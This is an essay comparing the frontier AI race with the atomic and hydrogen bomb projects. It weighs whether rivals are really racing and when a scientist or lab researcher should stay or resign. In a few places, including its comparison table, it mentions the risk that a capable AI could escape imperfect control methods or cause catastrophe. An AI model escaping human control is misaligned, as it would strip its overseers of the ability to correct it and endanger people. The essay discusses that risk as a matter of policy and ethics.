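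In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) returned to the premise that it matters who builds AI. He argued that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back, so AI development is unlike a roll of dice with fixed odds. He added that developers might also be "required" to hold a model back, which would not depend on any one company's lead.

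### Google or China

The rival differs from one statement to the next. Altman meant Google in 2015, Kaplan meant competing companies, and Amodei has named both commercial competitors and authoritarian powers, sometimes in the same essay.

It matters whether AI labs mean American competitors or China when they say someone else will build it, because evidence about one rivalry doesn't apply to the other. American competitors are close behind, which makes the race feel urgent, but it is hard to argue that a victory by one of them would be as catastrophic as a Nazi bomb. A Chinese victory might be much worse from an American point of view, but the urgency of that race depends on the lead over China. Someone who combines the urgency of the American rivalry with the stakes of the Chinese one makes the race look more desperate than either rivalry does alone. The remedies also differ. Congress could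 slow all American companies together, so none would have to trust the others, while slowing China would require an agreement or pressure, such as limits on its supply of chips.

China's capability is real. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic itself said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Similarly, Soviet physicists were studying the Super in 1949, before their government had decided to build it.

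### Races that are not there

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has drawn a warning from two people who wrongly believed they were in a race. One was Szilard, who feared a German bomb project that never became serious. The other was Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers and in the late 1950s was a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

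Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked on the "missile gap". American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there, and he didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961, by his account, a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Soviets could have built many more and had chosen not to. Ellsberg concluded that the earlier estimates had also been wrong about Soviet intentions, since a government planning a first strike would not have passed up its best chance to prepare one.

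Belfield argues that in both cases the scientists' work mainly made dangerous weapons arrive sooner, and he thinks the missile build-up came perhaps five years early. He grants that the physicists of 1939 were arguably right to act, given what they knew. He advises AI researchers to find out whether a rival is really racing before they start racing themselves. They could, for example, watch where computing power goes or whether leading researchers abroad suddenly stop publishing, as Flerov noticed in 1942 when he checked American physics journals. He also warns about secrecy, because officials classified the 1961 estimate so highly that few believers in the missile gap could learn that it had closed.

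One critic objected that two cases chosen because they fit a thesis can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield had himself mentioned that Americans made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a fission bomb. He accepted the objection and replied that he had not tried to measure which mistake was more common. He wanted only to give people a memorable example so that they would stop and check. That is a fair defence, but it means the history gives people a reason to check their estimates of rivals without telling them which way those estimates are likely to be wrong.

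His warning applies more to the rivalry with China than to the one among American companies, whose competition is obvious from the models they release and the results they advertise. A possible Chinese sprint towards superintelligence needs checking, and it will be harder to check than the missile gap was. Analysts could count launch sites in satellite photographs, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are often imprecise.

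Belfield mentions another mistaken race that is less encouraging for advocates of restraint. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet government had no means of confirming this and was inclined to suspect the worst. Its officials wrongly assumed the Americans were cheating, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### What the winner gets

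Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, points out that people in a "race" may be going as fast as they can even if going fast is not in their interest. She compares this to several cities, each hurrying to drag a huge wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. Whether the cities should hurry depends on what is inside the horses. If the horses may be full of enemy soldiers, the neighbours' hurry is a poor reason for a city to speed up.

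Whether a country should hurry to develop AI depends partly on how bad a rival's victory would be, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a country that develops AI carefully has a 50 percent chance of coming first, and there is a 10 percent risk that whoever wins loses control of the AI. If the country hurries, its chance of coming first rises to 80 percent, but the risk of lost control rises to 30 percent. Suppose also that the outcome is worth 1 if the country wins and keeps control, 0.5 if the rival does, and 0 if the winner loses control. Being careful then scores 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.675, and hurrying scores 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.63, so being careful is better. If the rival's victory is as bad as losing control, being careful scores only 0.45 and hurrying scores 0.56. With these probabilities, hurrying is better only if the rival's victory is worth less than about 0.35.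 An American lab might value a Chinese victory that low, but it would have trouble valuing a victory by Google that low.

The bomb builders faced a somewhat different problem. The Franck committee feared that the arms race would expose American cities to other countries' weapons. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken and provoking a war as dangers familiar from earlier arms races, but treat losing control to the technology itself as new.

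Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what happens if the winner does keep control, though. In his scenario, the United States reaches human-level AI a year or two before China, and the Chinese government sees that it can be done and starts its own crash programme. Branwen wants advocates of racing to specify what they would do with that lead. They might sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, share the technology or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. He doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options, and thinks the others leave the winner about where it started, but with a rival that is now racing. He compares this with the American monopoly on the bomb, which a few people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to preserve by attacking the Soviet Union.

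Branwen thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same thing once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a real rival project. The American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, which shows why the question is a good one. Anthropic partly answered it in practice by spending four months of its lead on cyber safeguards before releasing Mythos. A lead that allows time for precautions is useful even if it doesn't last, but months are a short time in which to learn to control superintelligence.

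Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, focuses more on why people build technologies like the bomb and AI than on whether they should. Tallarita, a legal scholar, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the builders' reasons and found several that he also hears from AI developers. Some thought discovery was inevitable. Others thought the enemy would build the bomb, and governments came to treat it as a mark of national power. Many could not quite believe in the catastrophe they described, and Tallarita admits that he has the same difficulty with AI. One of his examples is the British physicist James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project. In the spring of 1941, Chadwick realised that some country would build the bomb sooner or later. He started taking sleeping pills, and was still taking them every night 28 years later.

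Tallarita concludes that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will very probably be built for some of the same reasons as the bomb. That prediction may be sound, but it gives no one a reason to help build superintelligence. Chadwick was right that the bomb would be built "sooner or later", but the people who joined the project affected whether that happened in 1945 or 1955.

### Critics of the analogy

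All of these comparisons assume that AI is enough like the bomb for the bomb's history to be instructive. The comparison has entered official language in Washington. A congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and thinks nuclear analogies are leading policy in the wrong direction. She wants policy to give the government time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race to build it.

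Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide nearly alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a launch kills directly and within the hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, through the many people who may misuse it. Releasing a model also puts a powerful tool that can be improved into general use, which has no equivalent with nuclear weapons. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The 1949 debate looks fairly good by this standard, since Truman heard from a range of advisers who disagreed, and he answered to voters. No law requires an AI company's chief executive to hear from such a range of people before releasing a model.

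In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. He thinks people make the comparison partly because it is consoling, since the world survived the nuclear arms race. He argues that AI differs from the bomb in its political economy. The bomb makers struggled with their consciences, in his account, while today's dangerous technology is "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He adds a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

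This difference weakens the race argument as an explanation of what the labs do. If investors, employees and much of the stock market depend on AI growing, companies have a strong reason to continue whether or not a rival exists, and the rival may be partly an excuse. But Tooze overstates how pure the bomb builders' motives were. Teller told Szilard that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. The Manhattan Project also had no shareholders, yet it continued after Germany's defeat, so reasons other than profit can keep a project going after its original justification is gone.

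*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the Uppsala political scientist Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. In these works, scholars repeatedly acknowledge the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons: AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and there has been no Hiroshima to produce agreement about its dangers. Most scholars therefore reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, though it may fit military AI.

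Hatz nevertheless concludes that the analogy is worth keeping, because much of its value doesn't depend on close likeness. The differences between the cases can also be instructive. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, uses Soviet espionage at Los Alamos to argue that AI labs should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because even with very tight security, rivals would be close behind and the labs would have little time for that work. Hatz also passes on the caution that nuclear weapons are a single case and that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

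The most important difference for the race argument is in verification, because a company or country that could confirm its rival's restraint would have much less reason to race. Fermi and Rabi could expect a superbomb test to be very large and probably detectable. Training an AI model produces no such signal. Some researchers in Hatz's review propose monitoring the advanced chips needed for training, which come from a few suppliers, much as inspectors monitor uranium. One of them, Mauricio Baker, thinks this could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, if governments prepare the methods in advance. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controls on chips do little to stop a trained model from spreading once someone releases it.

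| | Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Frontier AI | How alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rival visible? | Programmes were secret, and both sides guessed | Companies compete openly, but a state's intentions and unreleased models are hard to judge | Alike for China, different for companies |
| Who is in control? | Governments | Private companies, which governments could regulate | Different |
| What is the motive? | Winning a war, then security in the Cold War | Profit, scientific and medical benefits, and national advantage | Partly alike |
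| Can the builder control the product? | Accidents and misuse were possible, but the weapon had no goals of its own | Methods of control are imperfect, and a more capable system might escape them | Different |
| Can others verify restraint? | Large tests were probably detectable, laboratory work was not | Software is hard to inspect, though monitoring chips might help | Partly alike, and probably harder for AI |

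## What individual scientists did, and the lessons for a career choice

A scientist who thinks a project is dangerous usually can't stop it and can only decide whether to work on it. An argument about what her country or company should do doesn't settle that decision. Joseph Rotblat, Robert Wilson, Hans Bethe and J. Robert Oppenheimer all worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and they made different choices about when to stop. They and their friends made most of their comments about those choices decades later, when they knew the outcome.

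### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. He reconsidered when Germany invaded Poland that September, by which time he was working in Liverpool. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he wanted a bomb only to stop Hitler from using one, by threatening to retaliate. Frisch and Peierls made the same limited case a few months later, and it held only while Germany might get a bomb.

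Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes a dinner that March at which General Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He could also see how much time and effort the Americans were putting into the bomb, which made a German bomb look unlikely. Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

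He also recorded why others stayed. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations would come true. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. By then the rival had dropped out, and none of the reasons he lists is the race argument.

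When Rotblat tried to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

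The essay leaves things out, as Rotblat himself warned. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues Chadwick partly pushed Rotblat out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see their former chief, a communist, and this had caused a row between Washington and London. It suited Chadwick to remove everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. But in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat said that Chadwick was unhappy about his leaving and expected trouble with the Americans. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, still calls the departure "far more complicated" than the essay, "but no less noble". The essay also probably gives the dinner with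 Groves too much weight. Rotblat stayed for about eight months after it, and he later said that the news about Germany made him go.

Rotblat's exit had no visible effect on the bomb and little effect on his colleagues, because they didn't know why he left. Even Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked, said in the documentary *Day After Trinity*, made before Rotblat published his essay, that he didn't know of anyone who had left.

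Rotblat's influence came later, mainly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. After Hiroshima he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics, though he first spent several years rebuilding nuclear physics at Liverpool. He helped to found Pugwash and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Some colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos until the end also took part in Pugwash, so he could probably have done this work without leaving early.

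### Wilson stays

Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting about the impact of "the gadget", as the laboratory called the bomb. He recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, that Oppenheimer warned him against holding the meeting, then came and dominated the discussion. The scientists asked why they were still building a bomb when the war with Germany was nearly won. Oppenheimer replied that governments were about to found the United Nations, and that it would be bad to organise the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. The others suspected that the military would keep an untested bomb secret. They agreed to go back to work and demonstrate the bomb.

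Oppenheimer's reason was respectable, but it applied only until the conference that founded the United Nations ended on 26 June 1945. The work continued after that, and the first test took place on 16 July.

Wilson said in the film that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany surrendered, and that he couldn't understand why he hadn't. Leaving "simply was not in the air". He remembered working day and night, as if someone had programmed him. After the war he gave up his security clearance and did no more weapons work.

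His regret was sincere, but his memories of the meeting don't quite agree. He put the attendance at about 20 in one account and between 30 and 50 in the other. The film places the meeting after the German surrender, while in the interview he dated it to between January and April. He also did more at the time than his regret suggests, since he asked in front of the director whether to go on and was persuaded to continue.

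### Bethe and Oppenheimer try to help from inside

Bethe led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos. He opposed the crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and after Truman's decision to proceed, he told the readers of Scientific American that a war fought with such bombs would destroy the liberties it was meant to defend. He at first refused to work on the bomb, but joined after the Korean War broke out, hoping "to clinch the argument that the H-bomb would not work", according to a biography by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

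Teller's original design failed, but in 1951 he and Ulam found one that could work. Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, write that Bethe and other opponents then helped build the bomb because they had to assume the Russians would make the same discovery. The Russians did, but only after an American test had shown them that an efficient design existed. Bethe led the theoretical work. Garwin and von Hippel, in *In Memoriam*, quote him as later saying, "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would", and adding that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament.

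The first is doubtful in Bethe's case. Somebody else would certainly have worked on the bomb, but colleagues treated his calculations as definitive, and a replacement would probably have been slower. The second is stronger. As a member of President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, Bethe prompted the study that led to test-ban talks with the Soviets and, in 1963, to a treaty banning all but underground tests. His published criticism of missile defence helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting it. But he had already been a leader of the Manhattan Project, so he might have had the same influence without working on the hydrogen bomb.

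In 1954, in a secret history of the project, he still called the weapon "a calamity". In 1995, aged 88, he asked scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons. He said individuals could influence events "by withholding their skills", which was nearly the opposite of what he had told himself in 1951.

Oppenheimer also hoped to use his influence. His brother Frank, another Los Alamos physicist, wanted to teach the public about the dangers of the bomb. In the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, Frank recalls Robert saying there wasn't time and he had to change things from within. Robert chaired the General Advisory Committee, but Truman rejected its advice on the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the next year, after a secret hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission declared him a security risk. The charges covered his left-wing past,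 a false story he had told security officers about a friend, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Wilson, who admitted he was passing on gossip, thought the deeper cause was a study of tactical weapons that had offended the Air Force. The government never asked for Oppenheimer's advice again.

### Would somebody else do it?

Bethe's remark is about replaceability, which the philosopher Bernard Williams explored in a well-known example in 1973. George, a chemist in poor health, has a family to support and cannot find work. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should accept, since his family gains and the weapons come more slowly. Williams doubted this conclusion. He thought it ignored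 George's integrity, because it required him to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans made that useful.

In 1975, Jonathan Glover argued against a related excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, with a hundred beans on each plate. If each bandit takes one plate, each has plainly left one villager hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even though nobody can perceive it. The same goes for an employee who makes a small contribution to a very large project. But Glover's example doesn't address the argument George's colleague makes, that someone else will take George's place.

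An example with invented numbers helps show how much that point matters. A safety researcher at a frontier lab is thinking of moving to an independent evaluator. A year of her work at the lab has a value of 4, which is the good her research does minus any harm from speeding up the lab's models. If she leaves, the lab hires someone else, so the loss from her leaving is the difference between the value of her work and her replacement's. The evaluator would also have hired someone else, so it gains her advantage over that person, say 3. Her departure also leads some colleagues to think harder about their own work, which adds 1.

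| | Careless replacement | Similar replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Her work at the lab | 4 | 4 |
| Her replacement's work | −1 | 3 |
| Cost of leaving the post | 5 | 1 |
| Gain from the new job | 3 | 3 |
| Effect on colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| **Overall effect of leaving** | **−1** | **+3** |

She should stay if her replacement would be careless and leave if he would be much like her. Her choice matters unless the gains and losses happen to cancel. Her exit could also discourage the careful colleagues who remain. If that made the effect on colleagues −3 instead of 1, she should stay with either replacement.

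The calculation also applies to someone whose research is harmful. If her work scores −10 and her replacement's would score −9, leaving prevents 1 unit of harm, not 10. That weakens her reason to leave but gives her no reason to stay, and she could do something useful elsewhere.

In practice she doesn't know who would replace her, or what that person would otherwise be doing. She may also guess in her own favour. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, describes meeting a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, the employee replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Most people with a good salary would find a more flattering reason, and it is easy to settle on the argument that someone else would do the job anyway.

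### The resignations of 2026

Researchers at AI labs publicly argued about this in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions (Fortune, 2026). He told TIME that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

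Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race would lead to shortcuts. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. His testimony is therefore better evidence of the mood inside the labs than of any particular failure.

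Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton didn't claim that this reasoning was wrong, but he thought that governments would not find the will to slow AI down while only the companies could see how fast it was advancing, and that he could help to change this from outside. In the terms of the example, he put a high value on the alternative job.

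Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had been Benton's manager, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed at Anthropic, which Stanciuc takes to mean that he accepts the race argument, under which stopping hands the frontier to "whoever is least worried about it". But that is a reason for Anthropic to continue, not for Hubinger to stay, because his resignation wouldn't hand the frontier to anyone. He would have a reason to stay if he does the job better than his replacement would. Given that he leads safety research and speaks this frankly about it, that may well be true.

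In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave AI companies. Bengio (2026) grants that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and he rejects both the claim that America must beat China and each company's belief that only it can be trusted. He also admits that he once played down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved. He has a stake in this advice, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing safer AI, and tells his readers that it needs people like them. The advice is also very general, and an employee whose likely replacement would be unusually careless should give it less weight than one whose job many others could do equally well.

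Unlike Rotblat, Coxon could say why he was leaving. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. It led Benton to explain himself sooner than he had planned, and Hubinger answered it publicly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, so nobody should count on getting this much attention by resigning.

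### Advice for someone deciding

The German case best supports Belfield's advice to check whether the rival is really racing. An employee will find this advice hard to follow because she seldom sees the evidence. Rotblat heard about Germany through Chadwick, and most of his colleagues had no such source. But he had already begun to doubt that Germany would build a bomb when he saw how much the American one required, and someone at a frontier lab can make a similar estimate of the cost of AI. Even when the rival is real, it may be unclear whether to join the work. The Soviets did build a hydrogen bomb, and it is still unclear whether Bethe should have worked on the American one.

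Another suggestion, from Lizka's Effective Altruism Forum post *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, is to write down your reasons for joining a project and what would make you leave, ideally before you start, and to share the notes with someone you trust. The notes should separate red lines, which mean leaving, from red flags, which mean thinking hard about whether to leave. Rotblat had spent months in 1939 working out why he could justify building a bomb, and this probably helped him notice when the justification was gone. But he is only one example, and even he kept working for most of 1944 in case the Germans found a shortcut. Written conditions can also give way under pressure, as Anthropic's promise to pause did.

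The plainest lesson from Los Alamos is to reconsider your reasons when the facts change. Frank Oppenheimer recalled that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered, because "the machinery had caught us in its trap". Wilson's meeting shows that reconsidering may not be enough. His group did it with the head of the laboratory in the room and no outsiders to consult, and found a new reason to continue. A new reason can be good, and ending the war with Japan was at least a serious aim, but it is worth asking whether you would have joined the project for that reason alone. Lizka also recommends talking to people outside your workplace, which secrecy made nearly impossible at Los Alamos and can make difficult at an AI lab.

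Finally, staying doesn't guarantee influence. Oppenheimer had about as much access as a scientist can get, but he lost the argument over the Super and then his clearance. Bethe's later career shows that insiders can sometimes achieve a great deal, though it took him years and he was exceptionally eminent. Leaving doesn't guarantee influence either. Rotblat's departure went almost unnoticed for forty years. Someone who stays to have influence could ask her managers for an example of a decision that a person in her position changed, even though the change put the company at some disadvantage.
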